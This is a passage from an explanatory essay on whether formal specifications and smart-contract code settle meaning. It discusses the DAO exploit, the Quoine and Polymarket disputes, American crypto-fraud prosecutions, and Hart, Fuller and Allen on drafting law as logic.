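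A freer translation can introduce errors. Greenman and colleagues asked people to translate a formula meaning "always, if red is on, it is off in the next state and on again in the one after". Eight of them wrote that the red light blinks forever, which is wrong because a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. A translator who added "this includes the case where the light stays off" would have given the formula's author something useful to check. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend showing people examples of the behaviour a specification permits.

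An AI model can do this translating, and it can also compare a formula with its source directly. AI audits of the *Annals* theorems caught mistakes that experienced reviewers had missed. But AI judges can be far too lenient, like the one that scored the miniF2F translations. A report of a specific fault is easier to trust than a report of no faults, because a person can check the fault, perhaps by running a counterexample. The *Annals* auditors also had carefully written papers to compare the formulas with. For a one-line request to a coding assistant, an AI auditor has little more information than the AI that wrote the specification, and if both are the same model, they may well make the same guess about what the user meant.

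### Who can say that a specification is right?

Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", and Goldweber and colleagues call human intuition "always the final oracle". This is true for many requests. For example, the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] could be [2] or [2, 2]. Lahiri's corrected specification forbids repeats, so it is wrong for a user who wants [2, 2], and nobody can discover this from the specification alone.

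People other than the author can still find many of the faults. Goldweber and colleagues were not experts in the systems they tested, but they knew without asking Amazon's customers that encryption shouldn't turn every message into the same byte, because no customer could want that. They needed to ask the developers about less obvious cases. For instance, one surviving mutation in the file server concerned data that exists only for the proof, and the server's developers confirmed that the gap was harmless.

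Users can also be wrong about a specification. The programmers who answered 3 instead of 0 are weak evidence of this, because the researchers had given them the task and the programmers may have misread it. The study doesn't show how often people give wrong answers about what they themselves want. Users may more often be undecided, like many of Galois's clients, and then their answer is a new decision. It is also sometimes unclear whose answer counts, as in the dispute over IronFleet's specification.

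Lahiri's claim is therefore best understood as one about authority. The user, or whoever is responsible for the system, makes the final decision about what it should do. They may still be bad at reading the specification, and they can get help finding its faults.

### Smaller judgements

These methods remove a little of the interpreting and divide much of the rest between software and people. Software can discover by itself that a condition never applies, but someone then has to work out whether the design or the specification is wrong. More often, the software finds a case and a person judges it, which seems to be a good division of labour. People did badly when they had to consider every plan that a formula allowed, and much better when asked whether one output was right for one input. The experiments are too different to compare their scores directly, but "should [4] be an acceptable answer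 here?" is clearly an easier question than "is this specification correct?"

The person answering also depends on the software to ask about the right cases. TiCoder looks for inputs on which its candidate programs disagree, so if all of them misinterpret the request in the same way, that point produces no disagreement to ask about. IronSpec's mutations reveal differences between a program and its specification, but may miss a mistake that both contain. Neither method would have helped much with the radar station at Thule, because software could have varied every number and condition in the specification without raising the question of what to do about the moon.

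## Does a smart contract's code settle what the parties agreed?

When a specification turns out to allow something odd, its author can decide whether to change it, but a contract has at least two parties, and once money has moved they may disagree about whether to change it. Promoters of smart contracts hoped to prevent such disputes by writing the agreement as a blockchain program that holds and moves assets automatically by its own rules. In principle, nobody has to interpret the program before it pays out.

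### From vending machines to Ethereum

*All smart contracts are ambiguous* (Grimmelmann, 2019) explains the appeal of smart contracts with the standard example of a vending machine, which releases a packet of sweets from row C4 when someone inserts $1.50. With an ordinary contract, the two sides may read the words differently, somebody may bribe the judge, or the loser may refuse to pay. A vending machine avoids all three problems, at least for selling sweets. But buyers can't see its program, its owner can tamper with it, and a thief can break the glass.

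A blockchain is meant to remove these weaknesses. It is a record of transactions that every participant can copy in full, with no single official copy. A transaction on the Ethereum blockchain can transfer its currency (ether), load a program or run one that is already there. Someone offers a smart contract by loading its terms as a program, and other people accept by sending the program a transaction. Each participant's computer then applies the same rules to that transaction, gets the same result and updates its copy of the record. The program controls the ether directly, so nobody has to collect it from an unwilling loser. Anyone who can read the code can work out beforehand what it will do in any situation, and promoters concluded that this left nothing to argue about.

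"Code is law" is the claim that users of a smart contract have agreed to whatever its code allows. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made the phrase famous around 1999, before Ethereum existed, but he meant that software controls what people can do online much as laws do. Software can do this without anyone's agreement. A vending machine controls its customers in the same sense, because they can't get the sweets without paying. But if it drops two packets by accident, few people would say that the owner had agreed to sell two for the price of one. The claim about smart contracts therefore requires evidence that people consented to whatever the code does, and in 2016 an investment fund called The DAO tried to provide it.

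### The DAO

The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was a venture capital fund with no managers. A smart contract on Ethereum held the ether that investors paid for tokens, and the investors would vote on which projects to finance. The fund raised more than $150 million in May 2016, according to Morris (2016).

Bitcoin Magazine's *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights* (2016) quotes the terms on the fund's website. Under those terms, every explanation in English was "merely offered for educational purposes", and if an explanation conflicted with the program, "The DAO's code controls". Anyone who bought tokens agreed to all the terms in the code.

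The rest of the wording is hard to reconcile with this. The website also warned investors that the software might contain "weaknesses or bugs". A program can have a bug only if somebody expected it to do something else, so the warning assumed a standard other than the code. A notice published with the code added that "contract" was only a programmers' term and did not mean that the code was legally binding. The website gave two locations for the authoritative code, the program running on Ethereum and the developers' public repository, which could differ because the developers could edit only the repository.

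The flaw was in how investors left the fund. To leave, an investor had to split off a "child DAO", a new fund running the same code, and move their share into it. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, compares the flaw to a cash machine that hands over money before deducting it from the account. Suppose an investor's share was 100 ether. Partway through the split, the contract passed control to a program belonging to the investor. That program could start the split again before the contract had reduced the investor's balance. Because the balance would still be 100 ether, the contract would pay out that amount again, and thirty rounds would yield 3,000 ether.

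On 17 June 2016, somebody used this method to take about $60 million. Three weeks earlier, Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell, had published a warning about The DAO with two colleagues. Sirer recalls that another colleague had described the danger of such repeated calls in August 2014.

The next day an open letter signed "The Attacker" appeared online. substance investor (2016), a member of the nettime mailing list, reproduced it in full in *Ethereum*. The letter's writer said they had studied the code, found a "feature where splitting is rewarded with additional ether", and used it to claim 3,641,694 ether. They quoted the clause that put the code above any description of it, and called any attempt to reverse the result a seizure of their property. The letter may not be genuine. CryptoCoinsNews reported that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin thought its digital signature looked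 "shady".

Whoever wrote it, the letter is about as good a case for "code is law" as anyone has made. Yet the writer also appealed to the code's purpose, suggesting that the feature was intended to encourage people to create child DAOs. If the code settled everything, its purpose would be irrelevant. The writer was interpreting the program much as a lawyer would interpret a clause, and the interpretation was implausible, since no investor would want a fund that let the first person to leave empty it.

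Lawyers at the firm Porter Wright reverse the argument in *Avoiding smart contract conflicts despite ambiguity*. People who act within the express terms of a contract are normally performing it, not stealing, so commentators who called the transfer theft must have thought that something outside the code defined the investors' rights. This seems to describe the commentators' beliefs correctly, but it doesn't prove that they were right about the law. American prosecutors have since put similar questions to juries in other cases.

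### The fork

The taker couldn't spend the ether immediately because ether moved into a child DAO had to stay there for 27 days, as Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) explained that day. The Ethereum Foundation's *Critical update re DAO vulnerability* (2016) proposed using this time for a "soft fork", a tightening of the rules that would make participants' computers reject any attempt to withdraw the ether. The foundation could write the new software, but participants had to decide whether to run it.

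On 20 July 2016, a large majority went further and adopted a "hard fork", a change to the rules that computers running the old software would reject. This change returned the ether to the original investors. A minority kept the old rules because they thought that reversing a smart contract defeated the purpose of having one. The blockchain therefore split into the majority's chain, which kept the name Ethereum, and the minority's, Ethereum Classic, which share a history up to that day. The taker kept the ether on Ethereum Classic, which Sirer writes is now worth far less than 1% of Ethereum.

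The fork also made The DAO's terms unclear. They identified the authoritative code by its address on "the Ethereum blockchain", but after 20 July either of two blockchains could be the one investors had meant.

### Grimmelmann's argument

Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thinks this kind of ambiguity is always possible. He argues that a program, being a string of symbols, can't determine what it means. In the programming language Python, 2\*\*3 gives 8 because the language's creator chose \*\* to mean "to the power of" and Python's users accepted that choice. If \*\* meant multiplication instead, the answer would be 6. The expression 3/2 gives 1 in Python 2.7, which drops the remainder, and 1.5 in Python 3.7, so it has a definite value only once people have agreed which version they are using.

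This resembles the philosophers' puzzles about following rules, but Grimmelmann accepts that programs have meanings. He argues that those meanings depend on a community's agreement, which can change or break down. He worries that people may not run the program as its authors intended. He sets aside Fetzer's point that hardware can fail, because on a blockchain the other computers would outvote a faulty one.

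Bitcoin went through both kinds of change in 2017. Its users first adopted an upgrade that rearranged the data in each block of transactions. They then disagreed about a second change, which would have raised the maximum block size from 1 megabyte to 8. Bitcoin split, and the supporters of larger blocks formed Bitcoin Cash, which later raised its limit to 32 megabytes. A 32-megabyte block is now valid on Bitcoin Cash but not on Bitcoin, and no technical fact determines which rule is correct for "the" Bitcoin blockchain.

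Grimmelmann largely accepts that blockchain splits are rare and that nearly all transactions execute without anyone objecting. Legal contracts have worked adequately for thousands of years despite the ambiguities of ordinary language, and he thinks smart contracts could be just as useful without being perfect. He also grants that programming languages reduce ambiguity in many cases. He disputes only the claim that code cannot be ambiguous. But he adds that code can fail more suddenly, because the users of a blockchain can change the effect of every program on it in a day, whereas English words usually change their meaning slowly.

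The reply has considerable force, because how often the meaning fails matters more to someone choosing between code and English than whether it ever could. But it shows less about whether the parties agreed. When a transaction executes without dispute, all the computers got the same result, but the parties may not have got what they expected. Someone who loses $500 through a badly written smart contract can't realistically ask all of Ethereum to reverse the loss. The DAO's investors could, partly because, by Sirer's figures, whoever took their money controlled 5% of all ether and another 10% was still at risk.

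The DAO is also a slightly awkward example for Grimmelmann, because nobody disagreed about what its code did. Every computer ran the withdrawals in the same way, and the fork moved the ether without changing what any instruction meant. The fork looks more like a community overruling a contract than discovering an ambiguity in one. Grimmelmann answers that these are the same thing on a blockchain, because users can change a program's effect only by changing how it runs, whereas a legislature can change a contract's legal effect without changing what its words mean. Either way, to know what they would end up with, investors had to predict what other users would do as well as read the code.

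### A trade at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what two traders had agreed when their programs made a deal that no person had seen. The programs ran on an ordinary exchange, not a blockchain, but the case raised much the same question as a smart contract does.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main trader. Its program placed about 98% of the orders that kept the market supplied with buyers and sellers. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program. As a result, the program could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing orders. The remaining orders dwindled over the next six days.

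B2C2, a trading firm, also used an automatic program on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, designed the program to calculate prices from the 20 best orders. He knew it would fail if there were too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April, the shortage of orders caused the exchange's software to classify two customers as unable to cover the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". A separate notice on its website allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts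 held that this was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given customers enough notice of it.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that lets a court undo a contract if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew. Both sides had left the trading to software, so it was difficult to decide who could have known about a mistake. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Judge Simon Thorley of the Singapore International Commercial Court considered what Boonen had in mind when he wrote the program, and found for B2C2. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision on the contract by four votes to one, but rejected his finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

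The majority stressed that both programs were deterministic, meaning that they always gave the same output for the same input, and that both had worked as designed. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would function properly, but in the majority's view that was not a mistake about the terms of the trades. Even if it had been, Quoine would have needed to show two things about Boonen:

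- He knew, or should have known, that only someone who was making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price.
- He was acting to take advantage of such a mistake.

The court would consider the programmer's knowledge from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. Otherwise, a programmer who discovered a fault later could let the program keep exploiting it. Boonen passed this test because he did not know about Quoine's fault and had thought trades at 10 bitcoin unlikely. He had set the price mainly to keep his program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

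Jonathan Mance, who dissented, thought it artificial to ask what Boonen could have foreseen months earlier. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would think on learning the circumstances of the trades. He found the answer in Boonen's own reaction, an email to Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords". He didn't believe that traders who use software accept the risk of being bound by whatever happens next, such as trades made after a mouse chews through the cable that supplies Quoine's prices. He would have allowed the trades to be undone, as long as this harmed no third party.

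Mance's test is closer to how people treat an obvious slip in a conversation. The majority's test gives traders more certainty, which matters because a trade may quickly lead to other deals. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges.

Neither test makes the code decisive. Everyone in court agreed about what the programs had done, but the judges still had to interpret the word "irreversible", decide which notices counted and assess Boonen's motives. If he had chosen the same price to catch traders whose systems had failed, B2C2 might have lost with the same code. Thorley expected the law to develop further once judges had to deal with AI systems that could be said to have minds of their own.

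### The reasonable coder

In *Smart legal contracts* (2021), the Law Commission, which advises the government on the law of England and Wales, proposed a test for interpreting contract terms written in code. A court should ask what the code would mean to a "reasonable coder", a reasonable person who knows the programming language. The meaning is what that person would understand the code to tell the computer to do, which may differ from what the computer actually does.

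In the commission's example, Alice and Bob have a contract entirely in code that transfers 10 ether from Bob to Alice every week. In the third week, an unforeseen upgrade to the programming language makes the program transfer only 5. If the code means whatever it does when it runs, Alice has no complaint, because Bob owed her only 5. Under that approach, running the code could never breach a contract written in it. Under the reasonable coder test, Alice can argue that the code required a transfer of 10 and that Bob still owes her the rest. The commission makes an exception for low-level machine code that no person can read, which can only mean what it does.

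The test also lets a court consider context, as it would for a contract in English. The commission cites a tax case in which a man entered a loss in the wrong box and explained this in a space for comments. The tax authority argued that the form was inaccurate because the authority's computer read only the boxes. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument and read the form as a whole, but left open whether the same approach applies to documents written in a computer language.

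Alice's case is fairly easy, because the program changed its behaviour after she and Bob had agreed to it. The DAO would be harder, because its withdrawal function has two reasonable readings. A coder who asked what the function was for would probably say that it paid each investor their share once, while one who knew about repeated calls would notice that it could pay many times. A court that preferred the first reading would be interpreting the code charitably.

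Courts may not often have to rely on code alone. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the commission thinks commercial contracts are usually too complex to write solely in code. Klass (2023), in *How to Interpret a Vending Machine*, also expects businesses to use smart contracts mostly alongside legal ones. A court can then compare the code with the English text, unless the parties have agreed, as The DAO's investors did, that the code prevails.

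### Whether Zelensky wore a suit

Many contracts depend on events that a program can't observe. Klass suggests that an insurer might use a smart contract to pay farmers according to rainfall, or that an avocado wholesaler might pay a trucking company less if sensors recorded a bumpy ride. Such a program relies on an oracle, a person or service that reports facts to it. An oracle may be a single trusted user, an automatic data feed, or a group that votes.

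Grimmelmann points out that an oracle also has to interpret. In one American case, a buyer ordered 100,000 pounds of chicken and expected young birds suitable for frying, while the seller thought any chicken would do. The judge considered dictionaries, trade usage, the negotiations and market prices, and found evidence on both sides. If a smart contract had governed the sale, the oracle would have settled what "chicken" meant by reporting whether the seller had delivered it.

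A much larger dispute of this kind arose in 2025 on Polymarket, a site where people use cryptocurrency to bet on yes-or-no questions. On 22 May it opened a market on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He usually dressed in military style, but in late June he came to a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and buttoned shirt, as 404 Media reported.

Polymarket leaves disputed results to UMA, an oracle whose users vote with tokens, so those with more tokens have more votes. Some bettors said Zelenskyy's outfit wasn't formal enough to be a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket caught in crossfire over Zelenskyy suit bet* reports that UMA had already ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. Bettors on the other side replied that most definitions would cover a jacket with a collared shirt and suit trousers. DL News quotes Calvin Hamilton, a UMA community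 member, who argued that under the market's rules the result depended on whether the media believed it was a suit, not on voters' own opinions. Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* names the BBC and the New York Post among the outlets whose coverage contradicted the token holders.

The voters did not accept this. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records three rounds of voting, with more than 92% of the voting power going against "Yes" in each. The market closed as "No" on 8 July, after $242 million in trading. Some bettors accused large token holders of manipulating the result. The vote shares can't show whether they did, because a large majority could come from a few people with many tokens or from many people who sincerely thought it wasn't a suit.

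Formal verification of the payout code would not have helped, since the dispute was about what input to give the program. Polymarket could have made this case clearer by defining a suit in advance as, say, a matching jacket and trousers worn with a tie. Somebody would still have had to judge whether a jacket matched, much as Jackson's definitions of "mother" kept needing further definitions. The rule about media reports was meant to avoid arguments over clothes, but it led to an argument about whose opinion counted. The judge in the chicken case had to explain his decision, and the losing side could appeal against his reasons. UMA's token holders only had to vote, and Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) notes that they could do so anonymously.

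## Have criminal courts accepted that whatever the code allows is permitted?

The Singapore judges and UMA's voters had to decide who should get the disputed money. A criminal court decides a narrower question, which is whether prosecutors have proved every part of the particular offence they charged. Three American prosecutions have tested the "code is law" defence, in which the accused argue that they only did what the code allowed. Judges threw out the convictions in one case and acquitted the defendants in another, and a jury convicted in the third. None of these decisions established that the code defines what is permitted.

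### What "borrow" meant on Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a trading platform run by smart contracts. Users could borrow cryptocurrency that others had deposited if they put up collateral, assets the platform held in case they didn't repay. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of Mango's token, MNGO. The smart contracts valued his holdings at the higher price and let him borrow cryptocurrency worth about $110 million against them. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he called this a "successful and legal trading strategy". Prosecutors say he never intended to repay.

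In April 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions for two unrelated reasons.

The judge vacated the two commodities convictions because of venue. Prosecutors have to bring a case in a district with enough connection to the crime. Eisenberg had been in Puerto Rico, and Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial* reports that his lawyers argued "not a single act" had taken place in the New York district. The judge agreed that the link was too weak. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) notes that courts rarely overturn a jury's verdict, especially over venue. The ruling did not decide whether Eisenberg had manipulated the price, and Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) explains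 that prosecutors could still retry him on those charges. In any new trial, the defence that Mango's code allowed his trades would cover only part of what he did, because he had also bought MNGO on other exchanges.

The judge acquitted Eisenberg of the third charge, wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money by deception. The prosecutors needed a false statement. They argued that he had made two when he pressed the "borrow" button, by promising to repay and by implying that his collateral was valuable. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes this as a common approach. When a trader hasn't said anything false, prosecutors suggest that the trading itself implied something false.

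Subramanian found no evidence that Mango required borrowers to promise repayment, or that its "borrow" function created an obligation to repay, "even if that's how the term is conventionally understood". Mango had no terms of service, and he observed that the button could just as well have been labelled "access collateral". The program itself had measured the collateral's value, so Eisenberg hadn't given it false information.

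The judge treated "borrow" much as a compiler treats a function's name. A programmer can rename a function throughout a program without changing what the program does, so the name alone can't create a duty to repay. But someone who sees the word on a button has little other information about what the button does. In an appeal brief of December 2025, the prosecutors argued similarly that the plain meaning of "borrow" includes an intent to repay. They also cited instructions in Mango's user guide for borrowers to pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio" above zero until they repaid the loan.

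The brief compares Mango's program to the software that banks use to approve loans, and adds that people could change or pause the program, as they did after Eisenberg's trades. The comparison fits the promise better than the collateral. A loan applicant may enter a false income that the bank's software accepts. Mango's program looked up a real market price, although Eisenberg had just driven it up. It is debatable whether such a price is the "actual value" of a token, as the judge called it. He accepted the program's measure, while the jury seems to have thought that Eisenberg had deceived someone.

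The case is before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, which does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. If the prosecutors win, the court could restore the jury's wire fraud verdict.

### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at MIT, took about $25 million from other people's trading bots. Their method relied on how Ethereum adds transactions to its record.

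Ethereum adds transactions in blocks, and a computer called a validator proposes each block. Most validators use MEV-Boost, an open-source program that lets them leave the choice and order of transactions to specialist "builders". MEV stands for "maximal extractable value", the profit available from including, excluding or reordering transactions. A "sandwich" bot makes this profit at the expense of other traders. When it detects that someone is about to buy a token, it buys some first, waits for the other purchase to raise the price, and then sells.

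The bot's trades work only if nobody disturbs their order. A go-between called a relay therefore shows the validator only the block's header, a summary of the contents. The relay releases the contents only after the validator commits to the block by signing the header.

*The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes what the brothers did, based on the court's opinion. They placed eight transactions as bait, and sandwich bots built trades around them. The brothers' validator then signed a header in which two important fields contained zeros instead of the correct values. The relay didn't check those fields and released the block's contents, so the brothers could see the bots' trades and substitute their own transactions. In one example that prosecutors showed the jury, a bot had swapped $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25 before the brothers interrupted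 the sequence. The exchange took about 12 seconds.

The prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. Blockworks' *Reasoning by analogy* reports that they called the scheme a "bait and switch", while the defence compared it to "stealing a base in baseball". The rules of baseball allow a player to steal a base by running while the other team isn't ready to stop them. "Some cried. Many have not slept," the jurors told the judge in a note quoted in Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*. They could not agree, and the trial ended without a verdict in November 2025.

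A year later, on 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. In wire fraud, a false statement has to be material, which roughly means it could influence whoever receives it. Clarke found that the false data in the header "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The relay's program never examined the two fields, so it would have released the contents whatever the fields contained.

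The missing check was therefore both the flaw the brothers exploited and the reason that exploiting it wasn't fraud. If the relay had checked the fields and the brothers had found false values that passed, those values would have influenced the program, and the prosecutors would have had a much stronger case. On this reasoning, fraud law protects a program that checks its inputs badly more than one that doesn't check them at all.

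*Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that Clarke accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design. But she described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", without the safeguards of a regulated market. She decided only that the evidence could not support these charges. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she wrote that she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was "right or moral", or even whether it broke a law that prosecutors hadn't charged them under.

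Her ruling ends the case. Once a trial has begun, American prosecutors can appeal a judge's acquittal only if a jury has already returned a guilty verdict that the appeal court could restore. Eisenberg's jury had returned one, but the brothers' jury had not.

### What an "honest validator" promises

The prosecutors also relied on what became known as the "honest validator" theory. Ethereum participants expect validators to be honest. On this theory, anyone who runs a validator implicitly tells the others that it will behave honestly, so the brothers deceived them by signing a header just to see what was inside the block.

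Coin Center, a group that campaigns for the right to use cryptocurrency networks, opposed the theory in a brief to the court, *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections to “Honest Validator” Theory*. The brief argues that "honest" is a technical term here, and means only "obeying the specified rules of consensus". Software can check whether someone has obeyed them without considering that person's intent. For example, if two transactions spend the same coin, only one can enter the record. The brief also argues that everyone expects validators to make as much profit as they can within those rules, and that the bots' owners were doing the same at the expense of ordinary users.

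The brief also argues that criminal law must give fair notice of what it forbids. If prosecutors could enforce unwritten standards of honesty, people who run validators would have to guess what they were. Ethereum had adopted its current system of validators only seven months before the brothers' trades, and the community was still debating how validators should behave. This is a strong argument against sending someone to prison for breaking an unwritten rule.

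The brief is less convincing about the written rules. It states that the brothers broke no consensus rule, but it also reports that Ethereum's software automatically penalised their validator for proposing two conflicting blocks, which it calls "non-conforming" behaviour. By the brief's own definition, the validator seems to have been dishonest in the technical sense. Coin Center answers that the automatic penalty, known as slashing, is the only consequence Ethereum's community has accepted for such behaviour.

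The code specifies that a validator that proposes two conflicting blocks loses some of its deposit ("slashing"), but not whether that loss is a price or a punishment. A driver might pay $50 to park in a garage or $50 as a fine for parking in front of a fire station, but only parking in front of the fire station is forbidden. Coin Center argues that slashing is more like the garage fee, quoting Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin and describing the customs of the industry. It may be right about those customs, but both are evidence about what people meant by the code.

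Toon reports that cryptocurrency lawyers praised Clarke's decision for invalidating the theory. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center had worried that the theory would let the government "impose its own code of conduct on Ethereum validators".

### A conviction for computer fraud

Jonathan Spalletta, a cybersecurity consultant from Maryland, was tried for taking about $53 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Uranium Finance in 2021. Prosecutors argued that he had exploited bugs in its smart contracts in two stages and that this had put the exchange out of business (Law360, *Feds Wrap Up Case In $53M Uranium Finance Theft Trial*). He was charged with computer fraud and money laundering (McClallen, 2026, *Maryland Man Convicted of $50M Crypto Heist*).

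Spalletta's lawyer told the jury that Spalletta had not actually damaged the exchange. Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears* describes this argument as aimed at the computer-fraud charge, on which the rest of the case depended. The exchange had lost $53 million and closed, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. One of the Act's offences is sending commands to a computer and so intentionally damaging it "without authorization". The lawyer's emphasis on damage suggests that this was the offence at issue. A defendant can argue that a smart contract that runs exactly as written isn't impaired, even if it no longer holds any money.

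The jury rejected the defence. It convicted Spalletta on 7 October 2026 after about two hours of deliberation, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*.

Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can be sure what persuaded this one. But if the charge did require damage "without authorization", the verdict is hard to reconcile with "code is law", the view that people are authorised to do whatever a smart contract's code allows. On that view, nobody could commit this offence by using the contract. The jurors presumably thought that permission depended on something else, such as what the exchange was obviously for. Law360's *Uranium Finance Jury Sees 'I Did A Crypto Heist' Chat* reports that they had also seen messages in which Spalletta appeared to write "I did a crypto heist", which suggests he didn't think he had used the exchange as intended.

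The verdict may not be final. Eisenberg's jury convicted him too, and the judge overturned its verdict a year later.

### Why the outcomes differ

The charges explain most of the difference. People usually exploit a program by sending instructions that it accepts, and they may not have to lie to anyone. That makes wire fraud hard to prove, because it requires a false statement. Neither Subramanian nor Clarke found a false statement that counted, so neither had to decide whether the code defined what the defendants were permitted to do. Computer fraud doesn't require a false statement, so Spalletta's jury could convict him without finding that he had deceived anybody.

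Juries and judges also reached different results. All three cases went to juries, of which two convicted and one could not agree. Both rulings in the defendants' favour came from judges, who applied the legal definition of fraud to the evidence. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that "I only did what the code allowed" may do little to persuade ordinary people.

In all three cases, the programs had run as written, and somebody outside the code had to decide whether to follow its letter or its purpose. Clarke acquitted the brothers even though she accepted that they might have frustrated the system's purpose. Spalletta's jury convicted a man although the smart contracts had carried out his instructions. The prosecutors' choice of charges influenced both results. An acquittal doesn't decide who should keep the money, because a civil court can apply a lower standard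 of proof and the tests of contract law.

Judge Subramanian also pointed out that Mango had no terms of service, and Judge Clarke that Ethereum had no terms of use. If Mango's users had promised in English to repay what they borrowed, the result on wire fraud might have been different, even though the program would have run exactly the same way. Mango's developers could have required that promise, but adding terms to Ethereum would be much harder because it has no owner to write them.

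## Does writing law as logic or code remove the need to interpret it?

The prosecutors in the cryptocurrency trials relied on statutes written in ordinary English, and the lawyers argued about what words such as "damage" covered. Since at least the 1950s, some lawyers have proposed drafting statutes with symbolic logic to prevent disputes, and several governments are now trying to write laws as programs. How much these approaches can achieve depends on why legal texts need interpreting.

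### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by doubtful cases where a judge has to choose. He later argued that better drafting can't get rid of this "open texture", because legislators can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. People who ban vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have considered whether to give up some of that quiet so that children can play with electric toy cars.

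Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, replied in the same year that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. Suppose some residents want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle, but few people would think the rule was meant to keep out a monument. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger who nods off at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train is asleep, but a man who has just settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow may still be awake. A police officer who went only by the word "sleep" would arrest the passenger instead of the man the law was meant to stop.

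Hart's defenders can answer that the memorial doesn't make "vehicle" unclear. On their view, the rule is clear but gives a bad result, and the judge has to decide whether to make an exception. This matters a good deal in legal philosophy, but much less to someone writing the rule as code. "For every x, if x is a vehicle and x is in the park, then x breaks the rule" has an exact logical structure, but "vehicle" is still vague, so the rule doesn't settle whether roller skates count. It also bans the memorial, and its author can add an exception for memorials only after thinking of them.

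Notation is much better at removing ambiguity of grammar, where a reader can connect the same words in more than one way.

### "Charitable or benevolent"

In *Symbolic Logic*, Allen (1957) proposed that lawyers use logic for the connections between clauses and ordinary English for everything else. In his system, a single horizontal line means "if … then" and a double line means "if and only if". He gives "or" two symbols, because it can mean "one or the other, but not both" or "one or the other, or both".

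One of his examples is a will that came before the House of Lords in 1944. It left money for "charitable or benevolent" objects of the executors' choice. English law allows a person to leave executors such a choice only if every option is charitable. Most of the judges thought that "or" offered an alternative, so the executors could have chosen something benevolent but not charitable, which made the gift invalid. A judge in the court below remarked that the money would go to the man's first cousins once removed, whom he had probably never heard of. The gift would have been valid if the will had said "charitable and benevolent".

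Allen had little doubt that the drafter would have written a valid will using his symbols, because they require the drafter to choose a meaning for "or". This assumes the drafter knew the rule about executors. Someone who didn't know it might have chosen "or both" and written a will that was more precise but still invalid.

The number of possible readings can grow quickly. Under section 65 of the Uniform Sales Act, an American model law, a seller could cancel a sale if three conditions held:

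- The buyer did not yet have the goods.
- The buyer had backed out, shown that they couldn't perform, or seriously broken the contract.
- The seller gave notice.

The section didn't make clear whether a seller could ever cancel without meeting one of these conditions, for example by another route that required no notice. Each of the three conditions could be essential or not, so the section had eight (2 × 2 × 2) possible readings. With Allen's lines, the legislators would have had to choose one of those readings.

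Allen also rewrote a test for the insanity defence by Jerome Hall, a leading authority on criminal law. Under Hall's test, the jury had to decide whether mental disease had left the defendant unable to understand the physical nature of the act, and whether it had left them unable to see that the act was wrong. Hall did not say whether an acquittal required both or only one. Readers can easily miss this gap in his prose, but anyone drawing the diagram has to choose between the two readings.

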